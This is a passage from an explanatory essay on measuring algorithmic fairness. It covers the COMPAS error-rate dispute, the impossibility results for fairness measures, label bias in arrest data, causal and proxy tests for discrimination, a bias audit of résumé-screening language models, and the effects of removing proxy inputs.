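In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the tool looks very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals than to the judges who use it. A judge wants to know how often a given rating is right, which predictive parity requires to be equal across groups. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being rated high risk anyway, which is the false positive rate. Both concerns are reasonable, but the dispute was hard to resolve because one system could not make both measures equal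 for the two groups.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed why it usually cannot. In any group, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the share of flags that are right (PPV, for positive predictive value) and the base rate p, meaning the share of the group with the outcome, satisfy

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. For example, if the PPV is 60% and the FNR is 40% in both groups, the FPR is 42% in a group with a base rate of 51% and 26% in a group with a base rate of 39%. That is a gap of 16 points. ProPublica found a gap of 21 points in the COMPAS data, where the base rates are close to these.

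Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, people without the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with the outcome. Call the average score x for people without the outcome and y for people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

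p = py + (1 − p)x

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. Even coming close to all three conditions requires almost perfect prediction or almost equal base rates.

These theorems apply to whichever outcome the analyst puts into the formulas, so they do not show that the COMPAS error gap was a harmless result of arithmetic, as many people concluded. In the two districts, the rearrest rates are 20.8% and 10.4%, so an auditor could blame the unequal error rates on unequal base rates. But the true base rates are both 26%, and the error rates are still unequal. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the measures at once, but they do not guarantee it.

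The choice of measure can change which group a model appears to disadvantage. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tested four machine learning models. Most failed nearly all the fairness tests that compared predictions with outcomes, and appeared biased against Black people. When the test instead compared people of different races whose other attributes were identical, some models appeared to disadvantage white people.

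### Unequal errors without bias

Critics of error-rate balance argue that a system can fail this measure even when its predictions are accurate and it applies the same standard to everyone. Diabetes screening is a good test of this argument because a laboratory can measure the disease whatever the patient's race. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, using a US health survey that includes laboratory tests. It assumed that screening benefits anyone whose risk is above 1.5%.

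This single threshold selects 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. It misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. The decisions violate both demographic parity and error-rate balance, although the doctor applies one standard and the risk estimates are accurate. To equalise the false negative rates, the doctor would have to screen white patients whose risk is above 0.9%, but Asian patients only if their risk is above 2.5%. Some white patients would then have unnecessary tests, and some Asian patients would miss tests they need.

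Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold concerns people at the margin, here those with a risk near 1.5%. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the margin, including people far from it, so it depends on how risk is spread within the group.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes the same argument about the Broward County data, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for violence. If a court's best threshold for detention were a 25% risk, equal false positive rates would require a threshold of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its explanation requires this order.) The court could also equalise the rates by making worse predictions for Black defendants, until their scores were barely better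 than guesses.

A false positive rate can also fall when policing gets worse. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 25%. Police then arrest 100 more Black people for minor drug offences, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The rate falls to 100 in 500, or 20%, although the court treats nobody better.

These are strong objections to defining fairness as equal error rates. They are a weaker defence of any particular system trained on arrests, because they depend on the estimated risks being right. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Like Skeem and Lowenkamp, they prefer to predict arrests for violent crime.

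*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* goes further and rejects the base-rate defence of COMPAS, arguing that no evidence establishes a substantially higher rate of offending among Black people. It also argues that a fairness constraint which seems to reduce accuracy may only be reducing agreement with biased arrest data. This is right in principle, as the two districts illustrate, but the claim about offending rates is too sweeping. The drug surveys support it, but the victim reports and self-reports that Skeem and Lowenkamp cite do suggest differences in serious violence. COMPAS predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, so its label mixes offences whose base rates may be quite different.

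### How a lender can redline and stay calibrated

Even when the label is accurate, a lender can discriminate with calibrated scores by ignoring information that would distinguish applicants likely to repay from those likely to default. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in riskier areas.

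In an invented example, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for loans. The East postcode has 800 of the Black applicants and 200 of the white ones, and the West has the reverse. In the East, half the applicants of each race have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. In the West, 80% of each race have the 5% risk and 20% have the 35% risk. The average default rate is therefore 20% in the East and 11% in the West. The bank refuses anyone with a score above 15%.

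| | Black applicants refused | White applicants refused | Refused among Black people who would repay | Refused among white people who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from postcode only | 80% | 20% | 78% | 18% |
| Score from individual risk | 44% | 26% | 35% | 19% |

Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated for both races. Demographic parity and error-rate balance reveal the effect of the postcode score, but the individual score, which uses the best information available, also fails both measures. The individual score produces a smaller gap, but no fixed cut-off for gap size would reliably separate redlining from a real difference in risk.

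An auditor could find the problem by fitting a better model to the information that the bank ignored. With that model, the bank would approve 1,300 people instead of 1,000, and only 5% of its borrowers would default instead of 11%. The bank would have to justify giving up that much profit to keep a crude score. The auditor can't run this check if the bank never collected the information, and the bank's scores could still be calibrated in that case.

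Some analysts use a weaker definition of calibration, which requires only that people with the same score default at the same rate in each group. A bank could pass this test by scoring every applicant as 1 minus their true risk, which would give its safest applicants the highest risk scores.

Calibration is still useful for finding groups whose risk a score gets wrong. In Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 were rearrested, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a 7 were rearrested at about the same rate as men with a 5. In the diabetes study, the model underestimated Asian patients' risk when it left out race and ethnicity. Nearly 2% of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15% had the disease.

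### How much label error would overturn a finding

In her COMPAS paper, Chouldechova warned that a significant share of the people counted as non-reoffenders might have reoffended without being arrested. US police solved only 46% of reported violent crimes and 19% of reported property crimes in 2015. To work out how much this could matter, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, assumed that the recorded outcomes of Black defendants were correct but that some white defendants were "hidden recidivists", who had reoffended but avoided arrest. These hidden recidivists represent any undercounting of white offending beyond whatever undercounting affects both groups.

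They first asked whether the COMPAS error gaps would disappear if both groups reoffended at equal rates. For that to be true, about 12% of white defendants, or roughly 23% of white reoffenders, would have to have reoffended without it being recorded. Because nobody knows which defendants these would be, the formulas give only ranges for the error rates. The white false positive rate would be between 5% and 29%, still well below the Black rate of 45%. The white false negative rate would be between 37% and 60%, still above the Black rate of 28%.

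The gaps in error rates therefore remain, and for most possible choices of hidden recidivists they are larger than the ones ProPublica reported. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk. If equal shares of the two groups reoffend, at least one error rate must differ between them. This is good evidence against the claim that different base rates explain the gaps entirely, but it assumes equal reoffending and does not establish it.

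The finding that COMPAS was calibrated was much easier to overturn. If hidden recidivists made up 7% of white defendants, the tool would fail a standard regression test whatever their scores, and it might fail with only 4%. A second test compared the groups at each score separately. Among more than 2,000 white defendants, 20 hidden recidivists would be enough for the tool to fail this test if they all had a score of 8. If no more than about a tenth of reoffenders could be hidden at any score, failing the test would take 30 hidden recidivists.

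The figure of 20 is a worst case, in which every missing arrest falls where it would most affect the test result. Even a statistically significant miscalibration may also be small. But passing a calibration test is weak evidence of fairness if so few missing arrests could reverse the result.

Label error can also make a fair tool look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a second model from Pennsylvania sentencing data and tested it on 55,031 offenders. Measured against rearrests, the model clearly overestimated the risk of white offenders. But if police had missed 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total, it could have been calibrated to actual reoffending. In that case, a developer who lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest data would have introduced a bias.

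Neither calculation establishes the direction of the real error. For drug offences, the offenders missing from arrest records are probably more often white. For robbery and assault, police data from 16 states suggest that they may more often be Black, at least among offenders known to the police. An auditor should therefore vary the assumed error in both directions, ideally separately for each type of offence.

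Fawkes and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to other measures and other faults in the data. Predictive parity was the most fragile measure, and measures that depended more on recorded outcomes were generally more fragile. They judged that 69% of the benchmark data sets had a proxy label problem and 85% had selection bias, where the analyst sees outcomes for only some people. For instance, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

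Experiments in which the correct labels are known confirm that label errors can hide a growing gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupted one group's labels in a set of face photographs, for a task in which a model marks the parts of an image. As the corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between the groups shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against clean ones. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect".

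The same error affects attempts to fix a model. In the simulated lending data of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), enforcing a fairness constraint failed whenever the constraint depended on the biased label. Demographic parity avoids that problem but ignores any real differences in the outcome.

### What each measure can reveal

None of these measures can show that a proxy caused a gap between groups, and those that compare predictions with outcomes are only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. An auditor who has only arrest data can still learn something by comparing both decision rates and error rates across groups, provided the audit also reports how the results would change if arrests missed more offenders in one group than in another.

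| Measure | What it can reveal | Proxy bias it can miss | What it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Unequal decisions, even when the outcome label is wrong | Biases that cancel out in the overall rates | Gaps that reflect real differences in risk or need |
| Four-fifths rule | Large gaps in favourable decisions | Large gaps in flags when most people get the favourable outcome | Chance differences in small groups |
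| Conditional parity | Unequal decisions about people with the same record or qualifications | Bias in the record itself | Gaps due to a legitimate factor that the auditor left out |
| Error-rate balance | Heavier burdens on people who will not reoffend | Gaps that a biased label hides or shrinks | Accurate decisions when groups differ in risk |
| Predictive parity | Flags that are right more often for one group | Unequal chances of having a record, as in the two districts | Flags that predict offending equally well but arrests unequally |
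| Calibration | Scores that overstate or understate a group's recorded risk | Biased labels, biased inputs and redlining | Scores that match offending but not arrests |
| Changing the race field | Direct use of race | Every proxy for race | Use of race to offset a bias elsewhere in the data |

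## Can causal tests and input tests separate direct from indirect bias?

A ten-point gap between two groups' scores looks the same whether the model penalises race itself, a neighbourhood or a missing qualification. Causal tests try to divide the gap according to how race or sex affects the score. Input tests check which of a model's inputs carry information about race or sex, and some also check whether the model relies on that information.

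### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram shows variables as points and effects as arrows. An arrow from neighbourhood to score means that moving someone to another neighbourhood would change their score, even if every other variable in the diagram stayed the same. If race affects where people live, neighbourhood is a mediator between race and the score. A confounder is a variable that affects two others. Age, for example, may affect both a person's income and their score.

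Each arrow belongs to an equation. Suppose a lender scores applicants, A is 1 for members of a minority and 0 for everyone else, N is a neighbourhood rating, and S is the score:

N = 20 − 3A + noise

S = 40 + 6A + 2N

Being in the minority adds 6 points directly. It also lowers the neighbourhood rating by 3, and each unit of rating is worth 2 points, so the neighbourhood path takes away 6. The total effect is zero, so both groups average 80 points. If the noise is the same in both groups, any threshold accepts the same share of each. A comparison of outcomes then shows no difference between the groups, although the lender treats people in the same neighbourhood differently and marks down the areas where the minority lives.

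To separate the two effects, write S(1, N₀) for the score a person would get as a member of the minority with the neighbourhood they would have had as a non-member. Then, on average,

total effect = S(1, N₁) − S(0, N₀)

direct effect = S(1, N₀) − S(0, N₀)

indirect effect = S(1, N₁) − S(1, N₀)

The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. If there are several mediators, such as neighbourhood and education, an analyst can let only one change. This isolates a path-specific effect, the part of the attribute's influence that runs through that variable.

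The analyst also has to decide which paths are acceptable. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, gives the example of a test question. The path is legitimate if one group does worse because its members have less of the ability being tested, but the question is unfair if equally able people from different groups perform differently on it.

A direct effect in a diagram differs from direct discrimination in law. In the earlier pregnancy example, European courts treat the discrimination as direct even though the effect runs through a mediator.

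### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues applied these diagrams to individuals in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To check this, an analyst infers the person's background factors (everything about them that the diagram does not explain), changes the protected attribute, and recalculates whatever depends on it. In their law school example, grades and entrance test scores depend on race, sex and the applicant's knowledge, which nobody can measure directly. The fair model estimates that knowledge and predicts from it alone.

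Counterfactual fairness is stricter than requiring an average effect of zero. If the neighbourhood path lowered scores by 12 points for half of the minority and had no effect on the other half, the average effect would still be zero, but everyone in the minority would score 6 points higher or lower than they would have otherwise. In the original example, however, the two effects cancel for every person, so the lender's score is counterfactually fair and the test detects neither effect.

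Counterfactual fairness also counts every path as unfair, including one through a qualification that the job requires. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the measure adds little to a comparison of decision rates. In simple diagrams, counterfactual fairness implies equal decision rates. If background factors are spread equally across the groups, and predictions depend on those factors but not on group membership, the predictions must be spread equally too. Path-specific effects avoid counting every path as unfair because the analyst can exclude legitimate ones.

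### Résumé screening by language models

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used path-specific effects to audit AI models that screen job applicants. Real résumés rarely state race or sex, so the researchers generated 60,884 artificial ones for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They took combinations of sex, race, age, state and education from a 2023 US census survey, estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey, and drew names from official records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé.

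Four language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite) scored the résumé text for suitability from 0 to 100. Four vision-language models, which can read images (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite), used the same scale to score pictures of the résumés with and without a synthetic photo of the applicant.

Yu and colleagues separated a path through education and experience, which an employer might justify, from a path through name and state, which they treated as demographic proxies. These mediators can affect each other, so the size of each effect depends on which one the analyst changes first. Yu and colleagues calculated the effects in both orders and averaged them.

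The table gives some of their results for gender. A positive number favours men.

| Model and résumés | Total effect | Direct effect | Through name and state | Through education and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers, text | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 |
| Mistral, construction labourers, text | +0.24 | −2.43 | +2.43 | +0.24 |
| Qwen, nurses, image with photo | +0.29 | −0.14 | +0.60 | −0.18 |
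| InternVL2, construction labourers, image without photo | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| InternVL2, construction labourers, image with photo | +7.16 | +7.36 | −0.39 | +0.19 |

GPT-4o-mini gave male and female software developers almost the same average score. Men gained from education and experience, and women gained about as much from the other two paths. Yu and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects offset each other in this way in 6 of 120 combinations of model, job, format and protected attribute. In another 6, including Qwen's scores for nurses, only the path through name and state had a statistically significant effect. These six effects ranged from about 0.1 to 0.75 points. Five concerned race, of which three favoured white applicants and two favoured non-white applicants.

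These counts are approximate, because an effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. Most of the total effects were also small, at under one point in 102 of the 120 combinations, and Yu and colleagues did not measure whether such differences would change who gets an interview. The largest effect occurred with photos added, when InternVL2 scored male construction labourers about 7 points higher than female ones.

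The direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found them in 49 of the 80 combinations without photos, although those résumés did not state race or sex. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute and used it. But the models could only have inferred it from the résumé, where most of the clues, such as names, belong to the paths the analysis was supposed to separate out.

The likely reason is that the analysis used coarser information than the models. It classed first names as typically male, typically female or neutral, and reduced the states to four regions and education to three levels. The models received the actual name, state and degree. If a model favours one "neutral" name over another, and more men have the favoured name, the analysis will count the difference as direct. Few men have typically female names, which also makes it hard to separate the effect of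 the name from the effect of sex. These "direct" effects are therefore good evidence that removing stated race and sex is not enough to remove bias, but they do not reliably show whether the bias is direct or indirect.

The study by Yu and colleagues probably understates the role of names in racial bias. They chose first names only by sex and age, and surnames only by race, so the résumés lack the distinctively Black first names that affected callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment.

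### The choice of diagram

An auditor can also misestimate the direct and indirect effects by drawing the wrong causal diagram. In the lending example, suppose the noise in the neighbourhood rating is wealth, which the lender can see but the auditor can't. Each unit of wealth raises the rating by one unit and also adds one point directly to the score. At the same rating, minority applicants are then 3 units wealthier than others, because they needed more wealth to reach it. An auditor who compares people with the same rating will find a direct effect of 9 points instead of 6, and a neighbourhood effect of −9 instead of −6. More data of the same kind won't correct the error.

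In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated 10,000 credit applicants and built in a direct penalty for women. They measured the share of decisions that would change if the applicant's sex changed along forbidden causal paths only. The share was 43% with the correct causal diagram. It fell to 1.2% when they left out the arrow from sex to the decision, so the audit missed the discrimination. Adding an incorrect arrow made little difference (44.5%).

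The exact figures deserve some caution because Kareem and Çeliktaş also report a large effect of sex through age, although age does not depend on sex in their published equations. But the main point follows from the method, because an audit cannot count harm along a path that its diagram leaves out. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that institutions publish their diagrams before using a system. That would stop a bank from choosing a diagram after seeing the results, but the bank could still choose a convenient one at the start.

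Arrest records pose a further problem because fair and unfair influences can pass through the same input. In the earlier example of two districts, policing produced the whole gap in flag rates, entirely through arrest records. An auditor who classed the arrest record as a legitimate qualification would wrongly find no unfair effect. If offending had differed between the districts, an auditor who classed the whole record as a forbidden proxy would have wrongly counted the effect of that difference as unfair.

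### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu raise a more basic objection in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They argue that causal diagrams wrongly treat sex as a separate force that acts on a person's other features. On their view, social relations and meanings are part of what makes someone a man or a woman in a given society, so an analyst cannot isolate sex and change it. Kohler-Hausmann made a similar argument about race in 2019, writing that it "cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment in the counterfactual causal model".

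Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, discusses Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of a prosecutor who reads arrest files. A conventional test changes the arrested person's race and keeps the place of arrest the same. If the place is Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the test compares a Black person whom the prosecutor expects to see there with a white person who seems out of place. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this comparison leaves out much of what race means to the prosecutor.

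One reply is to study what the decision-maker sees, since an experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on a résumé. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks" and propose studying one element at a time, such as a name or a neighbourhood. Testing only the name gives a clear answer about the name, but it may miss discrimination that depends on several traits together. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) also accepts that it is hard to say what changing only someone's race would mean, and looks for a solution within causal modelling.

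Leavitt argues that a causal effect of race does not require everything else to stay the same. A researcher can compare how one prosecutor would respond to two files that differ in race, location and prior record. This is possible because membership of a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so a white person arrested in Brownsville is still white.

In an invented example, a prosecutor charges 60% of people arrested in Brownsville and 40% of those arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, whatever their race. If 80% of Black arrests and 20% of white arrests happen in Brownsville, and the rest happen on the Upper East Side, the prosecutor will charge 56% of Black people and 44% of white people arrested. The effect of race is zero when location is held fixed and 12 percentage points when location is allowed to differ by race.

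The choice also matters in real data. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates, and found a clear preference when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity but detected none when those traits were held equal.

Leavitt's reply is a convincing defence of causal analysis, but it does not establish which of these effects amounts to discrimination. Leavitt says researchers have to defend that choice on substantive grounds. Anyone who reports "the effect of race" on an algorithm's score should therefore say which other traits were allowed to change.

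### Proxies that influence the decision

Input tests avoid some of these difficulties because they do not need a causal diagram of society. The simplest ones measure how closely an input is associated with the protected attribute. Correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line. Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the attribute, whatever the shape of the relationship.

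An input can be strongly associated with a protected attribute without the model using it as a proxy. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) therefore set two conditions for proxy use. Some step in the model's calculation must be closely associated with the protected attribute, and that step must influence the output.

They illustrate this with a bank that uses ZIP codes (US postcodes) to decide who gets a loan in four areas of equal size, two entirely white and two entirely Black. If the bank lends only in the white areas, its rule corresponds perfectly to race and determines who gets a loan. If it lends in one white area and one Black area, the ZIP code still reveals each applicant's race, but the rule is unrelated to race.

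A bank could also hide its use of race. Datta and colleagues describe one that offers loans to people with little interest in borrowing, who will probably decline. Suppose it makes offers to keen applicants from white areas and to uninterested ones from Black areas. If half of each group is keen, half of each group gets an offer, so demographic parity holds even though the bank refuses every keen applicant from Black areas. Datta and colleagues' method would still find the step in the bank's calculation that checks whether an area is white.

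They measure association with a form of mutual information that runs from 0 to 1. To measure influence, they replace the result of one step with the result for a randomly chosen applicant and calculate how often the decision changes. For the bank that hides its use of race, the association is 1 and the influence is 0.5, because the replacement differs half the time and the decision reverses whenever it does. For the bank that lends in one white and one Black area, the influence is also 0.5 but the association is 0.

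The analyst sets a minimum for each measure, and people then judge whether using a proxy is acceptable. In a model trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, the final decisions had almost no association with sex (0.005), but the first step, which checked whether the applicant was jobless, had a stronger association (0.020). Datta and colleagues note that a lender might justify using joblessness as a business necessity.

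Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements for identifying proxy use. They therefore examine the steps in the model's code, so their method requires access to that code. Two programs that always make the same decisions can get different results if they are written differently, and a developer could hide a proxy by rewriting the program. Their software can also miss many weak proxies scattered through a model.

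In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) looked for proxies spread across several inputs in models that add up weighted inputs. They allow a proxy to be any part of the sum, including a fraction of a term. If the score is 2X₁ + 3X₂, one possible proxy is 2X₁ + 1.5X₂. They measure a proxy's association by its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence by its variance divided by the variance of the score. They then use an optimisation method to search for parts that are high on both measures.

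They tested this on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting as victim or perpetrator. They did not have the police model, so they built a linear copy that explained about 80% of the variation in the scores of 290,085 people. The proxies for race were weak. Among the parts of the model whose association with race was at least 0.04 (a correlation of 0.2), the most influential accounted for only about 4% of the score's variance. Gang membership was the input most closely associated with race, and when they treated it as permitted, the remaining proxies were weaker still.

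This is reasonable evidence that the copy did not rely heavily on a stand-in for race among people on the list. It does not show that the list was fair, because the test cannot detect racial differences in who got onto the list or errors in the arrest and gang records.

Yeom and colleagues found much stronger proxies when they predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs. No single input had an association with race above 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Permitting any one input made little difference because others contained nearly the same information.

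In these data, race had an association of 0.48 with actual crime rates and 0.65 with the predicted rates. Yeom and colleagues say that the model amplified the bias, but some or all of the increase may arise because a regression's predictions leave out the random variation in crime rates. This strengthens the correlation with race even if the predicted racial gap is no larger than the real one.

### The most revealing part of a single input

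Measures of average association can miss an input that reveals a great deal about a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that looks for the most revealing region of each input. A region can be a single value, such as one country of birth, or a range, such as the lowest tenth of incomes. The test flags the input if the protected group makes up at least a threshold share, T, of the people in any region.

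Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an online lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, which include a way of adjusting flagged inputs so a lender can keep using them.

A fixed threshold such as 95% would require much stronger evidence to flag an input as a proxy for a small group than for a large one. Let p be the group's share of everyone in the data, so the starting odds that a person belongs to the group are p/(1 − p). The odds in a region are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of evidence, B, which is how many times as likely members of the group are as other people to fall in the region. A 95% threshold corresponds to odds of 19. If p = 0.5, the starting odds are 1, and reaching the threshold requires B = 19. If p = 0.03, the starting odds are about 0.031, and B must be about 614.

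Sharma therefore fixes B and calculates the threshold from it:

T = Bp/(1 − p + Bp)

With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for one that makes up a fifth, and 37% for one that makes up 3%. The evidence is equally strong in each case, but at the 37% threshold most people in the flagged region do not belong to the group, so a model that penalised everyone in that region would mostly affect non-members.

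Sharma compared the test with other measures on simulated data in which 20% of people belonged to the protected group. The next table shows the results for inputs with a strength of 19.

| How the input reveals the group | Highest group share found in any region | Mutual information | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rises steadily with the input | 81% | 0.204 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Share jumps in one range | 78% | 0.098 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
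| One rare value, held by 1% of people | 74% | 0.009 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The correlation and AUC barely detect the jump in one range, and mutual information barely detects the rare value. Sharma's measure gives similar results for all three, but they fall slightly below the 83% threshold, so the test could often miss a proxy of exactly this strength.

In the 1994 US census data, for example, the test flagged birth in China, India or Vietnam as a proxy for being Asian or a Pacific Islander. Mutual information ranked birth in the United States above all three, although being born there reveals little about whether a particular person is Asian.

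The test requires choosing the size of the regions and the value of B, and the data don't determine either. Small regions can reveal small groups, but they also produce false alarms. If a group makes up half the population and an unrelated input has 20 regions of five people each, there is a 47% chance that at least one region will contain only members of the group. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval to reduce this risk. For B, Sharma suggests looking at the strength of inputs that lenders already consider acceptable, such as credit scores. This is practical, but if those inputs are already strong proxies, other inputs like them will also be allowed.

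The test examines only one input at a time, which is its most serious limitation. In the earlier example of 25 weak inputs, each has a B of only about 2 in its most revealing tenth when the groups are the same size. None would come near a limit of 19, but the most revealing tenth of their sum has a B of about 90. Sharma acknowledges this and recommends also checking for disparate impact. The test also does not measure whether a model uses the input, which is the second of Datta and colleagues' conditions.

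Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic to find some combinations of facts that reveal a protected attribute. They look for the smallest sets of facts about an applicant that guarantee the decision, and check whether only one sex could have those facts. In their example from German credit data, all the unmarried people who wanted a car loan were male. An explanation for an approval that included "single" and "car" therefore applied only to men, although it did not mention sex. This method finds combinations that identify a group with certainty, so even one unmarried woman seeking a car loan would break the rule, and most proxies only make it more or less likely that someone belongs to a group.

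### When race is itself an estimate

All of these tests require data on who belongs to the protected group. US lenders usually lack this data, so they estimate race from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which gives each applicant a probability of belonging to a group.

These estimates can hide proxies. Suppose the method gives members of a group an average probability of 0.9 and everyone else an average of 0.1. If members make up 95% of the people in some region of an input, the estimated share will be

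0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

A test with a 95% threshold would miss this region. Sharma corrects this by lowering the threshold to 86% as well. The correction can be much larger when the group is smaller and the estimates are poorer. If the group makes up 10% of the population and its members have an average probability of 0.6, the threshold for B = 19 falls from 68% to 42%.

This correction requires a sample of people whose race is known. It also assumes that the average estimate for members of the group is the same in every region of the input. That assumption fails if the lender tests ZIP code, because the race estimates already depend on the applicant's address. A Black applicant in a mostly white area will tend to get a low estimated probability of being Black, and a white applicant in a mostly Black area will tend to get a high one. The test would then partly compare addresses with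 addresses. Other inputs that depend on location, such as local house prices, could have the same problem.

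## What happens when proxies are removed or corrected?

Developers usually respond to a risk of discrimination by removing the protected attribute from the model, then any inputs that seem too closely related to it. Either step can do harm. Newer methods try to keep the useful part of an input and discard the part that stands in for race or sex.

### Leaving out race

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out race in their diabetes study by comparing their model, which included race, with one that used only age and body mass index. The model without race estimated a 1.9% risk for a 40-year-old white patient with a body mass index of 20.5, above the 1.5% threshold for screening, although only 1.3% of such patients had diabetes. It underestimated the risk for Asian patients. With that model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from,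 and about 9% of white patients would have a test not worth its cost.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a similar case in college admissions, in which models predicted college grades for a national sample of teenagers. The model without race misranked Black students because test scores and other predictors related differently to college success for Black and white students. According to Mayson, adding race improved the predicted grades of admitted students and could also increase the share who were Black.

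Mayson makes the same argument about arrests, drawing on her time as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests were weak evidence of risk for a Black man but a bad sign for a white man. A model that excludes race gives both men's arrests the same weight.

This is a good reason to let a model weigh records differently by race, but only if the label is sound. In the earlier example of two districts, people with a record were equally likely to reoffend in both. Yet when district was added as an input, a model trained on rearrest scored those from the heavily policed district twice as high as the others. Adding race to a model trained on New Orleans arrests could likewise have raised Black men's scores.

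### Hiding criminal records from employers

Earl Gregory lost his job offer because Litton asked about his arrests. Many US states and cities now have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on an initial application. These laws remove an input that correlates with race, but human decision-makers usually still see the applicant's name.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications with distinctively Black or white names to employers in New Jersey and New York City. They did this before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. Employers who could no longer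 see a record probably guessed at it from race.

The evidence on employment is mixed. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020) found that ban-the-box laws, which delay employers' questions about criminal records, reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. After correcting mistakes in the list of laws, Anne Burton and David Wasser (2024) found a similar effect in one national survey but not in a larger one.

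A model that doesn't use names or race as inputs can't reproduce exactly what these employers did. But if a developer deletes criminal history and retrains the model, other inputs that predict the label, such as neighbourhood, will tend to gain weight. People with no record who live in heavily policed areas could then get higher scores than before.

### Deleting proxies

Deleting a proxy usually makes a model less accurate at predicting its label. Sharma removed education from a model that predicted income from Californian census data, and its AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.887. Mayson reports that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission replaced past arrests with past convictions because arrests predicted differently across racial groups, although the new model was less accurate overall. If a model is trained on arrests, lower accuracy may not mean that it predicts offending less well, because leaving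 out an input can improve predictions of offending while making predictions of arrest worse.

Deleting a proxy may also achieve little if other inputs carry the same information. Suppose two inputs each have a correlation of 0.5 with race and 0.6 with each other. Together they explain 31% of the variation in race, so 31% of race's original contribution remains when the developer leaves race out. Deleting one of the two inputs only reduces this to 25%.

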